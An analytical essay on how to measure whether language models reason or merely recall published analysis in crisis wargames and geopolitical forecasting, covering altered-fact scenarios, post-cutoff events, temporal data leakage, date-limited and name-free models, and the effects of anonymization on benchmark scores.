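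The players produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, and Payne asked whether they would invoke strategic theory explicitly or merely act in line with it. The passages he prints contain phrases such as "escalation ladder", "escalation dominance" and "classic security dilemma spiral". None of the passages mentions Kahn, Schelling, Kennedy or Cuba. The comparison of Gemini's deliberate unpredictability to Richard Nixon's "madman theory" is Payne's own.

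Some of the models' vocabulary came from the game. The prompts included "escalation control" and "action rung", the scenarios included "declining hegemon", and Beta's profile described its leader as unpredictable. "Madman" is better evidence of outside knowledge, because the word doesn't appear in the profiles and scenarios that Payne published, and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini used it for the idea that an opponent who thinks you reckless may give way.

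The models knew a concept from nuclear strategy, as any trained strategist would, but neither this nor the absence of names shows whether they recognized a particular crisis. Payne has put his code and full results online, so anyone can search them for names. A more informative test would be to ask each model before play which real leaders the profiles resemble, or to replace the biographies and force ratios and see whether the play changes.

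Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never launched an all-out attack. Payne writes that this distinction appears nowhere in Claude's training data as an explicit rule, which suggests to him that Claude arrived at it by reasoning. Outsiders can't check the training data, and the claim is hard to believe because a central argument of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) is that violence held in reserve is more useful in bargaining than violence already carried out.

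A passage from the first-strike scenario is better evidence of reasoning. In the scenario text, intelligence agencies have high confidence that an attack is imminent, but Alpha's profile, elsewhere in the briefing, rates the intelligence on its opponent only "moderate with significant gaps". On the first turn, Claude quoted the lower rating, warned that acting on flawed intelligence might cause the war it wanted to prevent, and chose to stand its forces down. Caution about false alarms is a common theme in nuclear strategy, but Claude could only have found the weak point in this warning by reading the briefing.

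### Changing one decisive fact

A designer can also write an altered-fact scenario, which keeps most of a famous published crisis but changes one fact so that the well-known answer becomes wrong.

Suppose a designer starts with a renamed version of the Cuban missile crisis. The missiles on the island are ready to fire, the air force can't promise to destroy all of them in one strike, and the advisers disagree about whether to blockade, bomb or invade. The designer then adds one sentence: "Two independent sources confirm that the missile crews have orders to fire if a foreign warship stops any ship bound for the island."

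Commentators admire the blockade of Cuba because it was a limited step that gave Khrushchev time to think. In this scenario, stopping even one ship may start a nuclear war. An air strike is no safer, because the crews of any surviving missiles would probably fire them. The best course is to keep the navy away from the shipping lanes, make the demand in private, offer a trade early and press the rival's leader to cancel the order.

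A reciting player recommends the blockade, perhaps under a softer name, and praises it for giving the opponent time. A reasoning player sees that the order has removed this advantage and turns to private bargaining, perhaps keeping a blockade in reserve until the rival cancels the order. It might also ask whether the order is a bluff that the rival wanted others to overhear. A player who makes a good case for a bluff could still prefer a blockade, so the grader should consider both how the player dealt with the order and its final choice.

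The central decision needs its own mark, because a total score can hide a failure there. On the ten-item sheet from the earlier invented example, the reciting player would recommend the step that sets off the missiles and still get 4 out of 10, with points for comparing the options, lining up allies, opening a private channel and having a concession ready.

The altered version also needs to be compared with two others. One is the original crisis, which shows what the player recommends without the order. The other adds a detail that is just as striking but irrelevant, such as an order for the missile crews to wear civilian clothes whenever a foreign warship is in sight.

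| Player | Original crisis | Order to fire added | Irrelevant order added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites | Blockade | Blockade | Blockade |
| Reasons | Blockade | Private bargaining | Blockade |
| Reacts to any striking detail | Blockade | Changes its advice | Changes its advice |

A model that still recommends the blockade in the second version may have overlooked the new sentence. To check, the tester can ask it afterwards what the crews will do if the navy stops a ship. If it answers correctly, it probably gave more weight to the standard answer it remembered than to what it had read.

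Success is harder to interpret, because a strong model might recognize the Cuban missile crisis, recall the usual advice and adapt it to the new fact, which is a useful skill in an adviser. The altered version tests whether memory overrides the briefing, but it doesn't measure how much memory raises the score when the usual advice is right.

### Precedents from other tests

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to 11 tasks that language models handled well, changing an assumption in each. For example, models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, or judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Wu and colleagues also asked simple control questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 and the other models of the time usually did better than chance on the changed tasks but clearly worse than on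 the usual ones. Lack of practice can explain part of such a drop, since people are slower in base 9 too.

In mathematics, researchers have tried the equivalent of writing new crises. GSM8K is a set of school word problems published in 2021. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems in the same style, which they called GSM1k. They matched the two sets for the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in a revised one. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

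The same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used a less laborious method for GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The smaller drops are weak evidence, because a score of 90% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as that a few of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The models had used these remarks in their calculations, which is why an altered-fact test needs the version with the civilian clothes.

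The 2026 experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues fit these results, since changing the numbers there also wiped out the gain from memorized maths problems.

The program that changes the numbers in a mathematical template also calculates the new answer. A program could just as easily vary the size of Tessara's navy or the days of gas left on Corrin in a crisis template, but someone would then have to decide what the president of Aldmark ought to do in each version.

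### Difficulty and cost

If a model scores 8 on the Cuban crisis and 6 on the new Corrin scenario, Corrin may just be harder. Zhang and colleagues could check whether their two sets of problems were equally hard by having people solve both. A wargame designer can do the same with experts, but the experts have read about Cuba too. Suppose they average 7.5 on Cuba and 6.5 on Corrin. Subtracting their 1-point drop from the model's 2-point drop leaves 1 point for the model's extra reliance on recall. But some of the experts' drop is also due to recall, so the subtraction removes part of what the designer wants to measure. People who know how governments work but have never studied the Cuban crisis would make a better comparison, though they would be hard to find.

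A reliable comparison also needs many crises. If scores vary from one crisis to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing ten famous crises with ten new ones gives a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Narrowing it to half a point would take more than 120 crises of each kind.

Few organizations could have the resources to write that many scenarios. Panda and Reddie describe wargame design as labour-intensive because it involves a plot, intelligence assessments, papers for the players and rules for judging moves. Payne saved work by setting seven scenarios in one invented world, but this means they are not independent of each other.

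Panda and Reddie suggest letting language models draft scenarios and search them for inconsistencies. They have in mind games with human players, where a familiar plot does less harm. When the player is a model, their own argument about training text is a reason for caution. If the literature leans towards threats and resolve, a model asked for an original nuclear crisis will probably write one centred on them, and a second model trained on much the same books will probably have learned the expected response. It seems safer for a person to devise the dilemma and the scoring sheet, and for the model to write the surrounding cables, weather reports and press cuttings. The one-sentence check described above would show whether the resulting crisis still had a stock answer.

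### Keeping a scenario private

A new scenario stays new only while few people have seen it, but others need to see it to check the study. In Payne's game, for example, random accidents replace a player's nuclear-level action with one that is one to three steps more severe. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that these accidents could only escalate a crisis, and that they caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Payne reports this himself, but he also writes in one passage that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far. The critic could challenge that description only because Payne had published the game's rules and results.

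Zhang and colleagues at first withheld most of GSM1k. A wargame designer could publish the rules, the grading method and a few retired scenarios while keeping the current ones private. On the day of the test, the designer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, for each private scenario. Anyone who receives the scenario later can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed.

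Even private scenarios can leak through ordinary use. Testing a commercial model means sending the briefing to the developer's servers. If the grader is another company's model, that company receives the briefing, the answers and the scoring sheet. The model under test has already finished training, so this doesn't affect its results, but the text could end up in a successor's training data unless the contract rules this out. Running open models on the tester's own computers avoids the problem only for those models. Human players may also write about the scenarios they have played.

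Once a scenario is public, commentary on it can build up quickly. Payne released his paper on 17 February 2026 with the leader profiles, the scenario prompts and the full list of options, and put the code and results online. Panda and Reddie discussed the study in April and remarked that language models would absorb their article too. By August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) was citing Payne's study alongside the US–China game by Lamparth and colleagues. A model trained on this material could know a winning strategy for the Alpha and Beta scenario before playing it. It could learn that restraint lost every open-ended game between different models, that opponents seldom backed down after a nuclear strike, and that a sudden escalation just before the deadline often won.

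## Using events the model cannot have read about

A designer can use a real crisis that the model has never read about, either by waiting for one that begins after the model's training cutoff or by choosing a model whose training text leaves out an older one. The model then can't recall the outcome, as it could if a known crisis were only renamed. The scenario also keeps the real countries, which an invented crisis gives up.

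### A war that began after the cutoff

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) covers the first week of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models tested. The researchers chose 11 points in time, from 27 February, the day before the first strikes, to 6 March, when Iran apologized to its neighbours. The points in between include Iran's retaliation, missiles fired towards British bases on Cyprus, damage to the nuclear facility at Natanz and Qatar's halt to energy production.

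For each point, the researchers compiled a file of news reports from 12 outlets, all dated before the event. The file listed the newest articles first and included up to 2,000 characters of each, for about 120,000 tokens in all. The pool of articles grew from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last. The researchers removed duplicate titles but did not otherwise edit the file, so the models had to handle repetition and conflicting reports.

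The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. They gave each model the file with one question at a time and required a probability at the end of each answer. Forty-two questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, were each specific to one point in time and had checkable answers. The researchers also asked five broader questions at every point: what the United States and Israel might do, what Iran might do, how other major countries might react, whether the conflict would become a global war, and how and when it might end. They read the answers to these five to see how each model's account of the war changed, but did not score them.

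The score for a checkable question is 1 minus the difference between the model's probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if it had not. As in SocietyBench, a model that always answers 50% gets half the maximum score. The average score was 0.72, and the models ranged from 0.63 (GPT-5.4) to 0.75 (Qwen and Gemini).

| Theme | Questions | Average score |
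|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and involvement of other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Energy and markets | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that models are more reliable about economic and logistical effects than about ambiguous politics. The worst answers fit this conclusion. After the damage at Natanz, the models on average gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done by the time of writing. But the economic theme's lead depends on four questions about Qatar's shutdown, which averaged 0.85. The five questions about attacks on oil tankers averaged 0.73, lower than the questions about the first strikes.

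The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an answer of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while an answer of 100% scores 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that confident models may look better for this reason, so GPT-5.4's low score may partly reflect caution. If 30 of the 42 events had happened, a model that answered 100% every time would have scored 0.71. The results don't include a baseline like this or any scores from human forecasters.

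The researchers put more weight on the written answers. Before the war, the models predicted a negotiated deal fairly soon. By the last point, they predicted that both sides would stop from exhaustion, without a real settlement. None predicted a direct war between major nuclear powers. Several also argued that the twelve-day war of June 2025, when Iran's response was restrained, was a poor guide to the new one. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could reason past a recent precedent. Claude, for instance, wrote that surviving the earlier attack had freed Iran's leaders from their fear of total war. But in answering another question at the same point, Claude credited this idea to an analysis in the news file from Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. Using events after the cutoff keeps commentary on them out of the training data, but the model may still read such commentary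 in the briefing. A designer who wants to test the model's judgment therefore has to remove opinion pieces and quoted experts from the briefing.

A cutoff also does not remove what people wrote about a war before it happened. Analysts had for decades discussed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and its effect on energy prices, which may be one reason the models did well on energy. Models tested on a war over Taiwan would likewise have read earlier analysis of it.

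The researchers put each question to each model only once. They gave every event at least a week to happen, but acknowledge that a longer wait could turn some "no" outcomes into "yes". Because of these limits, they treat the scores as support for a case study rather than as a benchmark.

All 42 questions also concern one war. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, using the example of questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who bet everything on one candidate would do very well if that candidate won and very badly otherwise. Similarly, a model that tends to expect escalation will do well on questions about a war that escalates. The 42 questions are therefore a much weaker test of judgment than 42 questions each about a different crisis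 would be.

### What can still leak

The paper prints all five models' full answers to the question of whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February. Four treat retaliation as still to come, but Claude's lists as known facts that Iran has already fired missiles at American bases in five countries and has named Mojtaba Khamenei supreme leader after his father's death. The study's timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. Claude could hardly have learned this in training. More probably, a news site kept updating a page under its original date, and the later text ended up in the file that all five models received. Claude gave the highest probability of the five, 95%, and so got the best score on the question. The paper does not mention the leak, which may have affected other answers less visibly because the models shared the same file.

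*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such leaks are when a forecasting system searches the web. The researchers retrieved about 100 pages for each of 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus, with Google's date filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

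Some pages had gained new material since they were first published. On a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database, first published in 2017, that listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article on the same subject had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The absence of an event can also reveal an answer. On a question from 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a model could read a CNN timeline that ran to 2025 and listed no such war.

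To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. They chose 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the model scored 0.24, no better than with no pages at all. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11. The same model made the forecasts and judged which pages leaked, though its judgments matched those of human readers on 76% of a sample.

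Even an unchanged page can leak hints of later events, because a present-day search engine selected it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to dates before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. The safest briefing is one that somebody saved as the crisis unfolded. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using such saved copies but did not test them.

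A model may also have information about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it described the two leaders' summit of 15 November. They can't rule out that it guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. They also note that developers may add later user feedback to a model's training, and that the hidden instructions in a chat product can contain recent news. For example, the instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's own training data ended in November 2024. Fog of War avoided the problem of hidden instructions by using the models without them.

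Tests can estimate a model's real cutoff, but they often don't give one clear date. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 from the developer, one of April 2024 from the model's own answers, and two breaks in its knowledge of events, in February 2023 and December 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The only strict limit is the model's release date, provided that the developer doesn't update the model afterwards.

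Questions written after the event can give away the answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. But a model told that its answer will be marked in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another were easy to answer for this kind of reason. In a third dataset, generated from news reports, simple classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

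Fog of War also uses turning points and questions that were chosen with hindsight. If someone asks on 28 February whether airspace across the Middle East will close, the question suggests that airspace is about to matter. To avoid this, people who don't know what happens next would have to write the questions day by day, and keep the ones about events that never happen.

### How soon such a test expires

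A test on recent events stops working once developers train new models on news of those events. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, about four months after its stated training cutoff. With the same gap, the first models trained on news of the events of early March 2026 would appear in July 2026. Their training data could also include the study itself, which came with a dataset of every model's answers. The original five models' scores remain valid, but newer models' scores can't be fairly compared with them.

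A tester might try to keep using an old test by telling a newer model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. Some of the questions were settled before all the models' training cutoffs and the rest after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only what anyone could have known before 1 January 2023. If this had worked, the models would have done no better on the older questions than on the newer ones, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics questions, perhaps because those events get so much coverage.

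Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. The models trained to reason at length had a larger gap than the other models, yet 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to later facts.

The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of the year, scored a much better 0.136. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, so a test that uses events from before a model's cutoff can rank the wrong model first.

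A designer who wants to track progress over several years needs a new crisis for each generation of models, and some crises are harder to interpret than others. Rerunning one old model on every new crisis would give a fixed point of comparison, though its briefing would need more background each time. The designer is also limited to crises that actually occur, so this method can't test judgment about Taiwan unless one of them involves Taiwan.

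### Models that stop at a date

The other approach keeps the famous crisis and changes the model. WarAgent's false history of 1914 was a crude attempt at this. Training a model from scratch on text written before the crisis is cleaner, and several groups now do so.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains models on Polish texts from before 1918, lists several language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024 and is used to remove look-ahead bias from forecasts. TiMaGPT covers 2011 to 2022 with twelve models the size of the smallest GPT-2. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, the largest model it covers, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930.

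Such models need protection against leaks too. Modern text-recognition software based on language models can insert present-day facts into a scanned newspaper, so Talkie's developers used the older kind. Developers also often teach a base model to follow instructions using a modern model's answers as examples, which can introduce later knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, whose developers avoided this by taking the examples from historical documents. They tested the model by measuring the probabilities it assigned to the words in descriptions of events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size, assigned similar probabilities to both.

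These models suit the outbreak of the First World War best. The survey lists no useful model for the Cuban Missile Crisis. The training data for the latest version of Ranke-4B ends in 1946, so it contains nothing about Fidel Castro or nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, while the data for the earliest ChronoGPT extends over 37 years of commentary on the crisis.

Probably none of these models could play a full crisis game. TypewriterLM does well on general benchmarks for a model of its kind, but it was trained on 54 billion tokens of text, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama-3.1-8B. A player has to keep track of several governments' aims over many turns and write sensible orders, which even much larger models have done unevenly. Shorter tasks are more feasible. A tester could describe the position on one day in July 1914, offer four courses of action, and compare the probabilities the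 model gives them.

A comparison within one family would be the most informative. The 1946 version of Ranke-4B has read about the war and the long argument over its causes, and the 1913 version has not. The later version may also be better at strategy in general, so both should play an invented crisis of the same period as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they score as follows:

| Version | July 1914 | Invented crisis |
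|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 1913 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Cutoff 1946 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The later version gains 1.1 points more on the real crisis than on the invented one. This difference would be a fairly direct estimate of inflation, which no crisis study has yet provided. But it would hold only for small models, and the results of Bordt and colleagues suggest that inflation in a large modern model could be bigger.

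A model trained only on text up to 1913 has no information about the First World War, but it also reflects the period's views on honour, empire and the usefulness of war. If it recommends an ultimatum where a modern model recommends a conference, those views could explain the difference as much as the missing history. This is another argument for comparing versions of one model family whose cutoffs are close together.

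### Models trained without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, kept recent text but removed the names. A program replaced the name of each person, place or organization with a label such as PERSON184, which stayed the same throughout a document but changed from one document to the next. This meant the model could learn how people write about presidents without learning anything about a particular one. For each model, the researchers trained a second model of the same size on the original text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than 20 billion tokens.

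The name-free models almost always failed to answer factual questions from memory. On one test, the 3-billion-parameter model got 3.8% right and its twin got 40.3%. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, because the researchers also removed the names from the questions, and a question like "Where was PERSON1 born?" can't be answered from memory. When given the relevant text, the name-free models did slightly better than their twins, at 49.8% against 46.8% on the same test. They also declined to answer more often when a search supplied the text and might have missed the right passage.

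A crisis test needs a player who relies on the briefing and admits when it is inadequate. But these models are too small to play, and the method removes the wrong part of the commentary. Cohen and colleagues left dates and numbers in place, and their program missed 10–13% of the names. They acknowledge that a model can still identify someone from a description. A model trained on an essay about Cuba would still learn the usual lessons of the crisis, which graders reward.

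Name-free twins could still be used to test the narrower question of whether knowledge tied to real names helps a model. It does if the ordinary model beats its twin on a crisis with real names but not on one with invented names. Some of that knowledge would be legitimate, such as how Japan's constitution limits its forces, so the lead would not measure score inflation alone.

### Predicting a decision and making one

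Every checkable question in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* is about what will happen, but an adviser has to say what a government should do. A model that on 27 February gave a 90% chance of American strikes had correctly predicted Washington's decision. The president would have needed to know whether the strikes would achieve their aim with acceptable consequences, which the forecast doesn't address.

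Predicting what a government will do can differ from choosing what it should do, because governments make mistakes and a good forecaster predicts them. A forecaster who predicted the ultimatum to Serbia and the mobilizations of July 1914 would have scored highly in WarAgent, even though these are among the decisions that historians criticize most.

Advice depends on conditional forecasts, such as what Iran will do if the United States strikes and what it will do if the talks continue. Suppose a model puts the risk of a closed strait at 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. The advice depends on the difference between these numbers, but after the strikes a tester can check only the first against what happened. Questions about how an adversary or a market will react to a move already made are still worth asking, because an adviser who gets those wrong will probably advise badly. The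 Fog of War study contains many such questions.

A designer could also put the model in the president's position on 27 February and have experts grade its advice. Unlike the model, the experts would know the outcome. People who know how something ended tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, so the experts might mark down a reasonable choice because the war went badly. To avoid this, they would have to grade within hours or days, before the outcome is known, and few experts are free in the first week of a war. A model grader whose cutoff precedes the crisis could do it months later, using the same dated news file as the player, although it would have been trained on the same pre-war literature.

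## What a fictional setting changes in the measurement

Evaluators can rename a real crisis, invent one or wait for a new one to keep a model's memory of published analysis out of its score. One objection is that human experts also rely on memory. They use what they know about the Cuban Missile Crisis in exercises, and a foreign ministry would hesitate to hire an adviser who had never read about it. On this view, a model that recalls a sound analysis at the right moment is doing what experts do, and a fictional setting merely hides its expertise.

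Whether that is right depends on what the score is for. People test an adviser on Cuba to learn how the adviser will handle the next crisis, which no historian has analysed. A person's good answer about Cuba is some evidence of that, because few people learn the literature without also learning to argue about it. A model can learn the literature without learning to argue about it. Suppose two models both score 8 on Cuba, then score 7.5 and 5 on ten crises written last month. The Cuba scores accurately measure their advice on Cuba, but they would not have helped anyone choose between the models.

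A ministry that wants a background paper on past blockades, or a check that its staff haven't overlooked a standard argument, should give full credit for recall and test with the real names. If the model will advise during a live crisis, a score that includes recall is useful only as far as that crisis resembles the published ones. Taiwan is an intermediate case, because the literature is large but the crisis that happens may not be one that analysts described. Anyone who claims that models reason about strategy as well as experts do needs a test that a model can't pass by recall.

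A tester who accepts the objection could also run an open-book test, in which every player, human or model, receives the best published commentary along with the brief. Memorization would then matter much less, and the grader would give points for applying the commentary to the situation in the brief. On the ten-item sheet described earlier, the seven published points would be very easy to get, so the sheet would need many more than three items that depend on the brief.

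### Separating the losses

A score drop after renaming combines up to three effects. The player can no longer draw on memorized analysis of the scenario. The player also can't apply legitimate knowledge of the countries, such as the limits that Japan's constitution puts on its forces. And the text may become harder to follow, for instance because the player has to remember whether Green or Orange controls the port.

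One way to separate these losses is to rename a second crisis that has no literature. A suitable partner for Cuba would involve the same countries in the same period, such as an invented dispute in 1962 in which Moscow demands that the United States leave its air base in Iceland. The model plays both crises with real names and with invented ones. Suppose it scores as follows, out of 10:

| Scenario | Real names | Invented names | Drop |
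|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba (published) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Iceland (new) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 0.4 |

Renaming removes country knowledge and ease of reading from both scenarios, but only Cuba has a published analysis to lose. So the tester subtracts one drop from the other:

points due to memorized analysis = (7.4 − 6.1) − (6.3 − 5.9) = 0.9

Using the 1.3-point drop alone would have overstated the inflation by almost half. The 1.0-point difference between real and disguised names in SocietyBench, the forecasting benchmark, corresponds to only one row of this table, and SocietyBench has no second row to subtract from it.

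The estimate assumes that country knowledge matters equally in both crises, that the model does not recognize Cuba under its new names, and that the Iceland crisis has no stock answer of its own. The table below shows what happens to the 0.9 points when one of these assumptions fails.

| Departure from the assumptions | Points due to memorized analysis |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Losing country knowledge costs 0.3 points more in Cuba than in Iceland | 0.6 |
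| The model still recognizes the renamed Cuba in 45% of runs | 1.6 |
| Commentary on other US–Soviet crises adds 0.2 points to the Iceland score, but only with real names | 1.1 |

The errors go in both directions, so the estimate cannot be treated as a minimum or a maximum. It is also a net figure, since recall can distract a model as well as help it.

The grader can introduce another error by giving more credit to advice that mentions Khrushchev than to the same advice about "the Premier of Orange". To prevent this, a program can convert all the answers to one set of names before grading. Invented names are better because they are less likely to remind the grader of the usual verdict on Cuba.

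Two crises are far too few. If the effect of renaming has a standard deviation of 1 point across crises, even a test with 20 published and 20 new crises has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. An estimate of 0.9 points would then be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5.

### Adding a fact sheet

The 0.4-point drop in the Iceland crisis still combines the effects of lost country knowledge and harder reading. The tester can separate the two by adding a third version with invented names and a fact sheet about the invented countries. The fact sheet might state that Green's constitution limits its forces to self-defence, that Blue's legislature must approve a declaration of war, and that Orange's leader came to power three years ago and has rivals in his own party.

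If the sheet raises the Iceland score from 5.9 to 6.2 and the Cuba score from 6.1 to 6.4, missing country knowledge caused 0.3 points of each drop. Harder reading caused the remaining 0.1 points of the Iceland drop. The 1.3-point Cuba drop came from the loss of memorized analysis (0.9), missing country knowledge (0.3) and harder reading (0.1).

The sheet also tests one of the assumptions. If it raised the Cuba score by 0.8 points instead of 0.3, country knowledge would seem to matter more there than in Iceland, and only 0.4 points could be attributed to memorized analysis. But the extra facts might also have helped the model recognize Cuba, and some of the 0.8 points would then come from recall. Running the identification test with and without the sheet would help distinguish these explanations.

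A sheet can also supply more information than the renaming removed. A model may have learned about Japan's constitution in training but not use that knowledge until the sheet mentions it. Researchers should therefore run the version with real names with the sheet too. If the sheet raises that Iceland score from 6.3 to 6.5, then 0.2 of the 0.3 points it added to the renamed version probably came from the reminder. With the sheet in both versions, the gap between real and invented names is still 0.3 points, so country knowledge explains only 0.1 points of the original drop.

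### What models lose when names disappear

No crisis study has run this comparison, but ordinary benchmarks provide evidence of how models perform without names. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested how removing personal information from a text before sending it to a model affects performance. They took 6,210 questions from 11 public benchmarks and used a program to replace each name with a tag giving its category and a number, so London became LOC-1 throughout a text and Berlin became LOC-2. Five models from 2024 answered both versions of the questions. Before scoring, the researchers put the original names back into the answers.

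The table gives the scores of three of the models, out of 100, first with the original text and then with tags.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 62, 64 | 84, 79 | 95, 91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 24, 21 | 23, 20 | 23, 19 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 74, 72 | 66, 64 | 72, 70 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77, 74 | 50, 49 | 82, 78 |
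| IFEval (following instructions) | 81, 77 | 75, 70 | 83, 79 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 88, 83 | 91, 88 | 87, 83 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 63, 55 | 47, 42 | 71, 61 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 70, 70 | 63, 62 | 75, 73 |
| RGB (answering from supplied documents) | 80, 32 | 69, 34 | 82, 38 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61, 60 | 70, 78 | 69, 74 |
| WMT 2014 (English–German translation) | 30, 27 | 24, 19 | 30, 27 |

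A crisis brief partly resembles both MuSR and RGB, which gave very different results. MuSR's problems are long, with an average of 67 mentions of names, and solving them requires combining clues over several steps. None of the five models lost more than 3 points on it, and one gained 2. In RGB, a model has to find the answer in several documents, some of them irrelevant, much as a player has to work through intelligence reports. All five models lost between 22 and 48 points. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, because a correct answer counts only if the right tag survives and the program converts it back.

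Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models depend more on names. Qwen, the strongest of the five on average, lost an average of 6.9 points across the benchmarks, and Teuken-7B, the weakest, lost 2.3. But Teuken scored 0 on ARC and 1 on HellaSwag even with the original text, so those scores could hardly fall. Qwen's average loss also drops to 3.2 points when RGB is excluded.

Some questions became impossible to answer. One asked what happens in a solar eclipse. After the program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with tags, the model chose the option in which one tag's shadow falls on the other. Another asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. The program replaced "Europe", and the model answered with a placeholder of its own. A third said that a euro cost $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asked what had happened to the currency. With both prices hidden,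 the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

These failures have different causes. In the Nobel question, the model no longer had the name it needed to apply its general knowledge, while in the euro question, the program deleted the facts that determine the answer. A fictional crisis should cause the first problem only when the brief relies on unstated knowledge of a country, which a fact sheet can supply. It shouldn't cause the second at all. A designer who wants to disguise the size of a fleet should change the number rather than remove it.

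Anonymization sometimes raised a score when it should not have. In one medical question, the program hid three of the four answer options, and the model's answer went from being scored as wrong to being scored as right. That score looks doubtful, because the published example gives the new answer as A and the correct answer as C. On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better with tags. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in its questions trigger false associations, similar to the distraction that Glasserman and Lin found with company names.

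The choice of substitute affects scores considerably. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 70 with numbered tags, 58 when every city became "[CITY]", and 52 when all names became the same blank. The model needs to tell countries apart, so "Blue" and "Orange" should work better than calling both states "a foreign power". Telling the model that the text had been anonymized made no consistent difference.

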